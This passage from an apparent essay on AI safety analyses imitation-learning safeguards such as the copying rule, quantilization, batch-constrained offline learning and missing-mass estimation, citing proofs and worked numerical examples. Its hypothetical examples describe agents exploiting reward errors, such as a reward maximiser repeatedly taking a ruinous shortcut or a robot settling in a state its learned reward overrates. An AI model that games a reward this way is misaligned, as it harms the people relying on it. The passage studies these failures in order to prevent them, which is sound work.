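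Some actions are safe only if the right action follows. Suppose the demonstrator pulls into the oncoming lane, passes a lorry and pulls back in. The agent later repeats the first move, but this time the lorry speeds up. The agent is now in an unseen state, with a car approaching, and the rule allows it only to query. If the demonstrator is unavailable, or needs ten seconds to answer, the agent has no permitted action. Pulling out still satisfied premise 4, because it did not lead immediately into a trap. A default action such as braking helps only if designers know that it is safe in every state where the agent might need it.

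The last condition is that the demonstrator never errs. If it takes a dangerous action once and no harm results, the rule permits the agent to repeat that action in that state forever. Rare errors do limited harm if the agent makes few queries. If each answer is unsafe with probability at most ε and the agent queries once in each of *N* states, the chance that its record ever contains an unsafe action is at most *N*ε, however long it runs. With 500 states and one error in 100,000 answers, that is 0.5 per cent. This bound does not apply to an agent that keeps watching the demonstrator, because its record collects more of the demonstrator's rare errors the longer it watches.

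### Hidden causes of demonstrated actions

Researchers have studied the siren problem more closely than the other failures. The siren is what they call an unobserved confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the demonstrator's action and its outcome. The siren makes the driver wait and also makes setting off dangerous.

Knowing how the world works is not enough to solve the problem. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2020) simulates a physician who sees a patient regularly, measures a hormone level and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's health also depends on mood and income, which the physician takes into account. A hospital replaces the physician with an agent that knows exactly how treatment affects health but, for privacy reasons, cannot see mood or income. This agent did no better than choosing treatments at random, and the physician did worse than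 random. An agent that saw both the hormone level and the treatment the physician was about to choose outperformed them all.

The physician's intention was useful because it carried information about the patient's mood and income, even though the physician used that information badly. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that an agent loses nothing by doing without such advice if the human's decisions depend only on what the agent can observe. Otherwise, asking the human at the time of the decision can be more useful than any number of stored demonstrations. The car without a microphone gets into danger because it relies on what the driver did on other days, and it would be safe if it instead asked the driver at every green light.

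Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, acknowledge that an expert who answers queries can resolve hidden causes, but they consider such an expert unrealistic in many applications. They work from a fixed set of demonstrations and separate what the expert sees from what nobody sees. In their example, a program learns to price airline tickets from an airline's past prices. The experts who set the profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs also move the final prices, and the experts do not know these costs when they set the margins. A recorded price is therefore not quite what the experts intended:

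recorded action = intended action + noise

The program can partly infer the season from the history of prices. The noise is harder to handle because it has also influenced that history, and a program that simply predicts the next price will learn to reproduce it. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from *k* or more steps ago is independent of today's. They look for a policy whose errors average to zero given only the history up to *k* steps ago. That history helps to predict the current situation but is independent of the current noise, so the noise cancels out. If *k* is large, the old history is only weakly related to the present and the method loses accuracy.

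Their method did better than earlier ones in simulated control tasks, but the policy it learns approximates the mean of what the expert would do given the history, and the mean is a poor guide to safety. If the expert steers left around an obstacle in one hidden condition and right in another, the mean is to drive straight into it. The copying rule never averages, so it would repeat one of the expert's two manoeuvres, though it could still choose the wrong one.

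Imitators that generalise can also go wrong when no variable is hidden. In causal confusion, the expert's actions correlate with features of earlier states that did not cause them. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so an imitator might learn to brake only when the dashboard brake light is already on, and therefore never start braking. An agent under the copying rule avoids this error if its state description is complete, because it compares whole states and doesn't have to decide which feature caused the action.

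Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested how much damage such correlations do in simulated mazes. In one task, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal while an unseen wind pushes it around. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns, for example, to turn right when the compass points east. When the wind pattern changes, the imitator steers into walls.

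Imitators that ignored the hidden causes almost never succeeded. The two new algorithms of Tagor and colleagues reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. They use a diagram of what causes what to choose which variables the imitator may rely on, and in the maze this excludes the compass. Choosing the right variables was not enough. An earlier method also excluded misleading variables, but otherwise just predicted the expert's next action. It reached 89 per cent of the expert's rate in a medium maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent with a simulated humanoid. Small errors carried it into states that the demonstrations did not cover. All these methods need a correct causal diagram, so whoever draws it takes on part of the demonstrator's burden.

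### Safe actions and a safe policy

The proof requires every action of the demonstrator to be safe. When people call somebody safe, they usually mean only that the person's behaviour as a whole seldom leads to disaster. An agent that follows the copying rule can be very dangerous if its demonstrator is safe only in this weaker sense.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to the same junction on every step and can take either a harmless long road or a shortcut that ruins it with probability 0.1. The demonstrator takes the shortcut once in 1,000 steps on average. The demonstrator's chance of ruin is therefore 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per step, and 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, over 1,000 steps. An agent that has seen the shortcut once and takes it every time has a more than 99 per cent chance of being ruined within 44 steps. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶.

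A reward maximiser has an incentive to do this if the shortcut saves time. One successful trip gives it no evidence of danger, and the rule permits the action.

| Who chooses at the junction | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator, for 1,000 steps | 9.5% |
| Agent that asks once and repeats the answer for 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Agent that watches the demonstrator for 1,000 steps, then takes the shortcut for 1,000 steps if it has seen it | 63% |
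| Agent that takes the shortcut on all 1,000 steps | almost 100% |

The agent that asks once is safer than the demonstrator, because it will almost certainly see the long road and then keep to it. The agent that watches for longer is much less safe, because the demonstrator has a 63 per cent chance of taking the shortcut at least once in 1,000 steps. If it does, that trip or a later one will almost certainly end in ruin.

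Rare actions can also combine into an outcome the demonstrator would almost never cause. Suppose an eight-digit code opens a valve that floods a building, and any wrong digit clears the keypad. The demonstrator doesn't know the code but sometimes taps digits at random. Starting from a clear keypad, it opens the valve with probability 1 in 100 million. The agent earns a reward for each correct digit, and the state includes the digits entered so far. The agent queries at the clear keypad until the demonstrator taps the right first digit, which takes ten queries on average. From then on, the agent can enter that digit itself and query for the second. After about 80 queries, the demonstrator taps the eighth digit and the valve opens.

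The agent obeyed the copying rule throughout. Every digit it entered was harmless, and the only unsafe action was the demonstrator's last tap, in a state that the demonstrator would almost never have reached alone. Cohen and Hutter warn of a similar weakness in systems where a mentor watches and intervenes. The mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the failure is too complicated for the mentor to cause by accident. The proof requires the demonstrator to be safe in every state the agent can reach, but a clean record is evidence about the states the demonstrator usually visits.

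### Limiting how often the agent repeats an action

A list of permitted actions records that the demonstrator took the shortcut but not that it did so only once in 1,000 steps. An alternative is to limit how often the agent may take each action relative to how often the demonstrator took it.

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule of this kind called quantilization. MIRI's November 2015 announcement of her paper gives the example of an agent that maximises profit on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the way human traders behave. It ranks actions by how well they serve its goal, then chooses at random from the best fraction *q* of the base distribution.

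Suppose there are 1,000 trading plans, that human traders are equally likely to follow any of them, and that two would cause a crash. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of the 100 most profitable plans at random. Even if both dangerous plans are among those 100, the chance of a crash rises only from 0.2 to 2 per cent. A maximiser would certainly cause a crash if one of the two was the most profitable plan.

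In general, write *p*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a* and *P*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Choosing from the best fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*:

*P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that each action does, with no action doing less than zero harm. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

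expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the demonstrator

This holds whatever the harms are, so designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, but they do need the demonstrator's expected harm to be small. No other policy within the limit serves the goal better, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Such a limit also forbids everything the copying rule forbids, because an action that the demonstrator never takes has *p*(*a*) = 0, and the agent can't take it either. The copying rule doesn't limit how often the agent takes a demonstrated action, so it lets the agent take the shortcut 1,000 times as often as the demonstrator. An agent that may take it at most twice as often has an 18 per cent chance of ruin in 1,000 steps, about twice the demonstrator's.

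The safety guarantee also limits how much the agent can improve on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator finds an excellent plan once in a million attempts, an agent with *q* = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. The agent also needs the demonstrator's action frequencies, and measuring the frequency of an action that occurs once in 1,000 steps takes thousands of observations.

The limit sometimes has to cover whole courses of action, not just single actions. A limit on each step is enough at the junction, because the danger of one trip does not depend on the others, but it fails at the keypad. An agent that quantilizes each digit separately with *q* = 0.1 always picks the best of the ten digits. Each choice stays within a tenfold limit, but over eight digits the factors multiply to 10⁸. That raises the demonstrator's 1 in 100 million chance of opening the valve to a certainty, so the agent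 opens it at the first attempt. If the agent quantilizes whole eight-digit sequences with the same *q*, its chance per attempt is at most 1 in 10 million.

In a Markov decision process, designers can instead compare how often the two policies visit each state, giving less weight to later visits. This covers the keypad because the demonstrator almost never reaches the state "valve open". A "quantilal" policy maximises reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio between these visiting frequencies. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that such a policy can be found exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The calculation requires a known transition rule, which a learning agent does not have.

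In the discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy suggested using the same idea to relax her assumption that the advisor never enters a trap, by limiting the Rényi divergence between the agent's policy and the advisor's. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the strictest is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities. If the advisor loses long-term value only very slowly, an agent that stays close enough to the advisor should also lose it slowly. She offered this as a research direction, without a proof for a learning agent.

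All these proposals leave designers to choose the size of the limit. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead compute it from data, given a level of risk that designers consider tolerable. Their method starts with a safe policy and an untested optimised policy. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimised policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. As β increases, the combined policy moves from the safe policy towards the optimised one. Suppose the safe policy takes the shortcut on 0.1 per cent of steps and the optimised policy on 99 per cent. The combined policy then takes it on about 1 per cent of steps for β = 0.1, 9 per cent for β = 1 and 50 per cent for β = 10.

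To choose β, the method reuses records from the safe policy. It estimates the combined policy's risk as a weighted average of the recorded harm, with more weight on actions that the combined policy would take more often than the safe policy. It adds a margin by assuming the worst possible outcome for the next case. It raises β from a small value and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The expected harm is at most the tolerance plus a term that is small if replacing one record hardly changes β.

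In simulated molecular design, this control kept the share of unusable candidates near the chosen level, whereas the share rose above 80 per cent without it. Moderate limits, which allowed more than 60 per cent of candidates to be unusable, also led to slightly better designs, probably because the program wasted fewer trials.

Prinster and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee holds on average over situations and data, not for each decision, and that it assumes a stable mix of situations. Where harm is permanent, repetition is also a problem, because a tolerance of one ruin in 1,000 trips allows a 63 per cent chance of ruin over 1,000 trips.

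### Staying within recorded data

Work on offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, has produced a rule much like the copying rule, but for a different reason. Offline agents learn from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, and cannot test actions while they learn.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how badly standard algorithms can fail under this restriction. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, its estimates of their value grew without limit, and it failed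 to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error. The agent has to estimate the value of actions missing from the record, and some of the estimates are far too high. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions it has overestimated. An agent that could act would try the action, get a worse result than it predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot run that test. Giving more weight to the relevant records does not help either because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) explains, reweighting cannot reconstruct state–action pairs that are absent from the data.

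The remedy is to use only "batch-constrained" policies, which can reach only combinations of state and action that the record contains. Such a policy may not exist, because a recorded action can lead to a state for which the record contains no action. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore require the record to be "coherent", meaning that every next state in it must also appear as a state from which somebody acted, unless the task ends there. Coherence ensures that an offline agent has a recorded action to repeat at the next step, just as the demonstrator's availability under the copying rule ensures that an agent that can query has somebody to ask.

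If the record is coherent and every action has a single fixed outcome, learning under this constraint finds the best policy that stays within the record. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. The result does not hold for actions with chance outcomes, such as the shortcut. An agent that learned from one successful trip would conclude that the shortcut never fails. Ten trips in a row would all succeed with probability 0.35, and a record of those ten successes would still make the shortcut look perfectly safe.

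Exact matches are rare when states and actions are continuous, as with the angles and forces of a robot's joints. The practical version of the algorithm therefore trains a second model to propose actions similar to those in the data, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It matched or outperformed the policy that produced the data in every task. Plain imitation did better only when the data came from an expert acting without errors. When the demonstrator acted at random 30 per cent of the time and imprecisely otherwise, the algorithm did much better than the demonstrator, because it could use the rewards to tell good recorded actions from bad ones.

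The constraint keeps the agent's value estimates accurate. It makes the agent safe only as a by-product, and only if the data are safe, because it allows any recorded action, including a reckless one. *Batch-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Distribution Network Reconfiguration* (2020) applies the method to electricity networks, where the record may contain the past choices of human operators. If those operators never made a dangerous switching decision, an agent that stays strictly within their record is also safe, subject to the same conditions as the copying rule. An agent that proposes similar actions may not be, since a small change to a safe action can make it unsafe.

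## States in which the demonstrator was never seen

In an unseen state, an agent that follows the copying rule can only query the demonstrator. The rule forbids even standing still, because the agent has never seen the demonstrator do so there. The agent's safety therefore requires the demonstrator's time, and the amount depends on how often the agent enters a state for the first time.

### How often the next state is new

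Suppose each step brings one of 1,000 equally likely states, independently of earlier steps. The probability that a given state has not come up in *n* steps is 0.999ⁿ. This is also the expected value of the missing mass, the statistical term for the probability that the next state is new.

| Steps so far | Missing mass | Expected queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 632 |
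| 5,000 | 0.7% | 993 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | almost 1,000 |

The agent queries on 632 of the first 1,000 steps but only 361 of the next 4,000. After that it queries about seven more times, with the last query at around step 7,500 on average.

With a missing mass of 0.7 per cent, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of meeting a new state at any one step, but about a 50 per cent chance of meeting at least one in 100 steps. A spacecraft that had to act for 100 steps without radio contact would run the same risk of reaching a state in which the rule permits no action.

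With a million states, the missing mass is still 99 per cent after 10,000 steps, and the agent has queried on about 9,950 of those steps, so the demonstrator has chosen nearly every action. Only twenty yes-or-no features are enough to produce a million states, and each further feature doubles the number. The car in the earlier example needed a microphone because its description of the state left out the siren. Adding the siren makes the copying rule safe at that junction, but it also doubles the number of states in which the car has to ask.

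If the state is the whole history, it never recurs, so the missing mass is always 1 and the agent queries on every step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses the history as the state to avoid assumptions about the environment. Its imitator therefore can't follow the copying rule and has to generalize from one history to another.

Real situations are not equally likely, which usually increases the missing mass. If state *s* has probability *p*(*s*), the expected missing mass after *n* independent observations is the sum of *p*(*s*) × (1 − *p*(*s*))ⁿ over all states. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 states each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, and one everyday state has the remaining 80 per cent. After 5,000 observations, the expected missing mass is 7.3 per cent, about 11 times as much as with equally likely states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove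 in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that the expected missing mass is at most 4/9 of the number of states divided by the number of observations. That limit is 8.9 per cent here, so the example is close to the worst case.

### Estimating what the agent has not seen

Designers seldom know the number of states or their probabilities, but they can estimate the missing mass from the observations alone. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Biologists now use the same quantity to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence. The Good–Turing estimate is

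missing mass ≈ number of states seen exactly once / number of observations

The estimate works because any observation in the record can be treated as the next one after all the others. Its state would then be new only if it appeared nowhere else in the record, so the share of observations whose state was seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new state. After 5,000 observations of the 1,000 equally likely states, about 34 states will have been seen exactly once. The estimate is 34/5,000, or 0.7 per cent, which agrees with the direct calculation.

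On average the estimate is almost exactly right, but a single estimate can be well off. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. With 5,000 observations, that corresponds to a typical error of 1.1 percentage points. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take about 620,000 observations. When the missing mass is very small, no method always gives even the right order of magnitude, because no estimator is proportionally accurate in the long run for every distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

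A low estimate is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The states missing from a long record are the rare ones, which include fires, breakdowns and medical emergencies. If an emergency has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per observation, a record of 5,000 observations has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. The estimate also assumes that future states arise in the same way as past ones. This may not hold if the demonstrator produced the record and the agent now acts alone, because the agent's actions then help to determine which states it meets.

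### Guessing instead of asking

In a state where the demonstrator was never seen, most imitators guess the demonstrator's action instead of asking the demonstrator. They use a program trained to predict the action from the state. This method, called behaviour cloning, needs the demonstrator only while the designers collect the data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the states that the demonstrator visits. One wrong action can take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In the worst case it never recovers, so if its first error comes at step *t* of a *T*-step task, it loses *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Averaged over the possible times of the first error, the loss is roughly *T*²ε/2 when *T*ε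 is small. Ross and Bagnell's general bound is *T*²ε.

| Length of task, with ε = 0.001 | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Steps lost if the first error is final |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The designers first train an imitator on a record of the demonstrator performing the task. The imitator then performs the task, and the demonstrator specifies what it would have done in each state the imitator reached. The designers add these states and actions to the data, train a new imitator on all of it and repeat. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the imitator's mistakes lead to. In their tests on a racing game and on Super Mario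 Bros., DAgger outperformed the earlier approaches.

With DAgger the bound falls from *T*²ε to *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the training data from all rounds. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane can be back in the centre within about three steps, so *u* is about 3. For *T* = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 3 instead of 1,000. But if the wrong action leads into a trap from which even the demonstrator cannot recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the improvement disappears.

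DAgger's queries also differ from those under the copying rule, because the demonstrator only reports what it would have done while the imitator carries out its own choice. If a car in training steers towards a ditch, the label "steer left" improves the next version of the program but does not stop this car from going in. Designers can let the demonstrator take control part of the time, as Ross and colleagues suggest for the early rounds. Their guarantee still concerns the program at the end of training, and it assumes that training can start again after every failure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda observe that all earlier formal work on imitation assumes an environment that restarts. For a driving program, that assumption holds only if the program gets a new car after each crash.

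### Whether queries can remove the problem

Ross and Bagnell showed that the *T*² bound is tight by giving an example in which a particular imitator, with error rate ε, does as badly as the bound allows. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that a single demonstration is enough for perfect imitation in this example, so they asked what the best possible learner could achieve. Their learner copies the demonstrator in every state that the data cover, so all its loss comes from unseen states. With |*S*| states, episodes of *H* steps and *N* demonstrated episodes, its expected loss is at most about |*S*|*H*²/*N*. They also constructed environments in which no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 1,000 states and 100 steps, limiting the loss to about one step's reward takes on the order of ten million episodes.

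The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the demonstrator during its *N* training episodes. In the worst-case environment, any wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no useful information until the episode ends. The learner therefore does best in training by following the demonstrator throughout, so it learns only what a recording would have shown it. After training it has to act alone, and eventually it reaches an unseen state and has to guess. An agent under the copying rule avoids this loss because it can still query the demonstrator whenever it reaches a new state. Queries made only in training don't give the same protection, since they may teach the learner nothing about the states it reaches later.

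A learner that knows exactly how actions change the state can also plan its way back from an unseen state to a familiar one. This lets Rajaraman and colleagues lower the bound to about |*S*|*H*^1.5/*N*, which cuts the number of episodes needed in the example by a factor of ten.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, researchers took the *T*² bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions the length of the task has no effect on plain behaviour cloning.

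They analyze whole episodes. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, and let ρ be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choices at least once in an episode. Both go through the same states until the first departure, so ρ is the same whichever of them acts while the other only indicates what it would have done. The imitator loses nothing in an episode without a departure, and at most *R*, the largest total reward an episode can give, in an episode with one. Its expected loss is therefore at most *R*ρ, a bound that does not contain *H*.

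It remains to keep ρ small. Older analyses counted the steps on which the imitator was wrong. Foster and colleagues train it with the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log of the probability that the imitator gave to each recorded action. Over an episode, the sum measures how improbable the imitator found the demonstrator's whole course of action. Minimising it therefore fits entire episodes, and long episodes contain more evidence than short ones. If the demonstrator's policy is one of |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

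expected loss ≤ 8*R* × ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

after *n* demonstrated episodes. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, the loss is at most 1.5 per cent of *R*, whether an episode has 100 steps or 100,000.

Unseen states can still be dangerous under this result. It depends on a short list of candidate policies, from which the learner can infer how the demonstrator's behaviour in one state bears on its behaviour in others. Without that knowledge, the candidates include every way of assigning actions to states. For 1,000 states and ten actions there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies, and the same guarantee of 1.5 per cent would take about 1.2 million episodes. The bound also allows an imitator to depart from the demonstrator without warning. If it does so in 1.5 per cent of episodes, it will do so about 15 times in 1,000 episodes, and a single departure into a trap is enough to make it unsafe.

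The length of the task comes back into the bound when the conditions change. For a deterministic demonstrator, the number of episodes needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount grows as follows:

| | Same policy on every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward bounded | does not grow with *H* | in proportion to *H* |
| Reward of up to 1 on each step | in proportion to *H* | in proportion to *H*² |

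If the demonstrator chooses at random between actions, the number can grow as *H*² even with the same policy on every step. If no candidate matches the demonstrator exactly, the imitator's unavoidable error per step can again be multiplied by *H*. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that a learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this amplification, but efficient algorithms can only partly reduce it.

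Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the imitators' losses did not grow with the length of the episode. The losses did grow in a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrator, which had to be more complicated for longer sequences.

### What queries still add

Foster and colleagues also proved that queries bring no general improvement when the candidates include the true policy. Queries do help in particular cases. In one constructed example, the demonstrator never visits a certain state, but its action there would reveal which of two policies it follows. Recordings never show that action, but a learner that deliberately goes to the state and asks needs only a few episodes. An agent under the copying rule would not go there on its own initiative, and going is sensible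 only if the way there is safe.

Another advantage is that the learner may not have to reproduce the demonstrator's policy. Suppose a courier chooses between two equally fast streets according to an elaborate private habit. An imitator that has to predict the choice must learn the habit, but one that knows how good each street is can ignore it. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that queries the demonstrator in the states the learner itself reaches. The learner only needs to be able to represent the value of each action to the demonstrator. They prove that this is not enough in general for any method that learns from recordings alone. A learner that earns the same reward by a different route visits different states, which the recordings do not cover. In experiments where the learners had smaller neural networks than the demonstrator,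 the new algorithm did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on values, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller.

### When errors grow exponentially

In two situations, the length of the task matters far more than *T*² would suggest.

In the first case, the demonstrator is unreliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who, on each step, slips with probability η and acts at random in some fixed way. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If the learner has only recordings of episodes *H* steps long, the number it needs contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(*H*+2), even if it is told how often and in what way the expert slips. With η = 0.05, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 150 billion for 500 steps. If a single slip puts the expert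 on a different path, hardly any long recording shows the intended path to its end. A learner that can query the expert can follow the intended path itself and ask what to do on every step, and 95 per cent of the answers will be free of slips. The number of episodes it needs then grows at most as *H*², so going from 100 to 500 steps multiplies it by at most 25. If the intended policy is deterministic and the slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action, the number need not grow with *H*.

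Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small task, adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert that got 20 per cent of its steps wrong. The methods that queried did much better than cloning, but the difference was small when the expert was reliable.

The second situation arises when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. An imitator can exactly match a choice between "left" and "right", but its angle will always be slightly off, so every state it reaches from then on is, strictly speaking, new. If each step enlarges the deviation by 20 per cent, an error of 1 millimetre becomes 9 metres after 50 steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves.

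The proof resembles the two-world example. The learner is in one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings do not show which. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that reproduces the demonstrations therefore destabilises one of the systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, learned policies started out closer to the expert than a controller that did nothing, but in the long run that controller did better than all of them.

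Some methods avoid this result in stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues got better results from imitators that commit to several actions at a time, and from imitators that choose at random in a way that depends on the state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies committing to several actions at a time, together with having the demonstrator act from a wider range of states. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, plain cloning works, because the data include the demonstrator's corrections of small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable and the data are not spread in this way, no method without interaction can avoid exponential growth in error.

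Designers can also round continuous actions to a finite list. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that, even in a stable system, the worst-case loss from this rounding and from limited data grows at least in proportion to *H*. Rounding the states, or treating all states within some distance of an old one as seen, makes the missing mass meaningful again. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate in this way. Neither method shows whether an action that was safe in one state is safe in a nearby one.

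### Beliefs about places the agent has not been

A value learner can still act in a state with no demonstrated actions, because it chooses actions using its beliefs about the world and about what people want, and does not have to copy the demonstrator. As with BoMAI, convergence theorems cover only the paths that the learner or the demonstrator follows, and the learner's beliefs about everything else can stay false forever.

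Suppose a household robot considers two hypotheses: the cellar stairs are sound, or they are rotten and will collapse under it. Nobody uses the cellar while the robot is watching, so both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it sees, and their posterior probabilities never change. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.99 that the stairs are sound, that probability is still 0.99 after a billion observations. By then its predictions about the rest of the house may be perfect, but their accuracy is no evidence that it is right about the stairs.

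The consequences depend on the direction of the error. A robot that wrongly believes the cellar stairs are rotten stays off them, never finds out, and loses only the use of the cellar. A robot that wrongly believes they are sound goes down as soon as it has a reason to, and learns the truth when they collapse. It corrects the harmful error only through the harm, which more experience of the same kind would not have prevented. A safe agent therefore has to leave some of its beliefs untested or learn from somebody else whether they are true.

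Christiano's point that an agent can become safe in the limit by learning from disasters also applies here, provided that the agent survives them. But this may take a long time. If a million states are equally likely at each step, the agent needs about 14 million steps on average to see them all. If the state is the whole history, the agent never stops encountering new states.

### Reward functions that fit every demonstration

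A value learner also needs to know what the outcomes are worth, and even unlimited demonstrations may not determine this. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. They find that usually many do.

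Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. One harmful case is a reward function that gives every state the same reward, which fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Another is that a person who always picks the best action under one reward function behaves exactly like a person who always picks the worst action under its negative. Only an assumption about how people choose can rule out the second explanation, because both predict the same behaviour in every state, including the unseen ones.

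The ambiguity that matters most here concerns states that no demonstration reaches. Suppose the household robot watches a person who can stay in the hall or go to the kitchen, and who always goes to the kitchen. The door to the greenhouse is locked throughout. The robot considers two reward functions:

| Reward per step in | Hall | Kitchen | Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
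| Function B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

While the door is locked, going to the kitchen is the best choice under both functions, so every demonstration fits both equally well, and more demonstrations with the door locked would not change that. When the door is later open, the robot should go to the kitchen if A is true and into the greenhouse if B is true. If the robot gives B a probability of *q*, it expects *q* per step from the greenhouse and 0.6 from the kitchen, so it enters the greenhouse if *q* is above 0.6. But *q* is still the prior probability the designers chose. If A is true, the robot loses 0.6 on every step it spends in the greenhouse.

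An agent that follows the copying rule would not need to know which function is true. The open door makes the state new, so the agent would query and then do what the person did. The answer would also help a value learner. If the person walks past the open door and goes to the kitchen, B becomes less likely, provided the person knows what the greenhouse is worth and chooses accordingly. Even then, the choice shows only that the greenhouse is worth no more than the kitchen. It does not distinguish A from a third function that gives the greenhouse 0.5, and that difference would matter if the kitchen were closed.

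### Small errors in the reward and large losses

A small average error against people's judgements on a large sample of situations is only weak evidence that a learned reward function is safe to maximise, because the agent maximising it does not stay within the sample.

Suppose the true reward is 0 in one state, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the sampled situations, and 0.6 in every other state. The learned function gives that one state a reward of 1 and is right everywhere else, so its average error on the sample is only 0.0001. An agent that maximises the learned reward will go to that state if it can and stay there, earning a true reward of 0. It loses 0.6 per step, which is 6,000 times the average error. If the state were ten times rarer in the sample, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the agent would behave the same way.

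A bound on the loss requires a limit on how far the agent's behaviour may differ from the sample. Let ε be the average error on the sample, and consider only policies that visit no state more than *k* times as often as the sample contains it. Under each of these policies, the average error is at most *k*ε. The learned function can therefore overrate the policy that the agent picks by at most *k*ε per step, and underrate the truly best policy in the group by at most *k*ε. Together these give

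loss per step ≤ 2*k*ε

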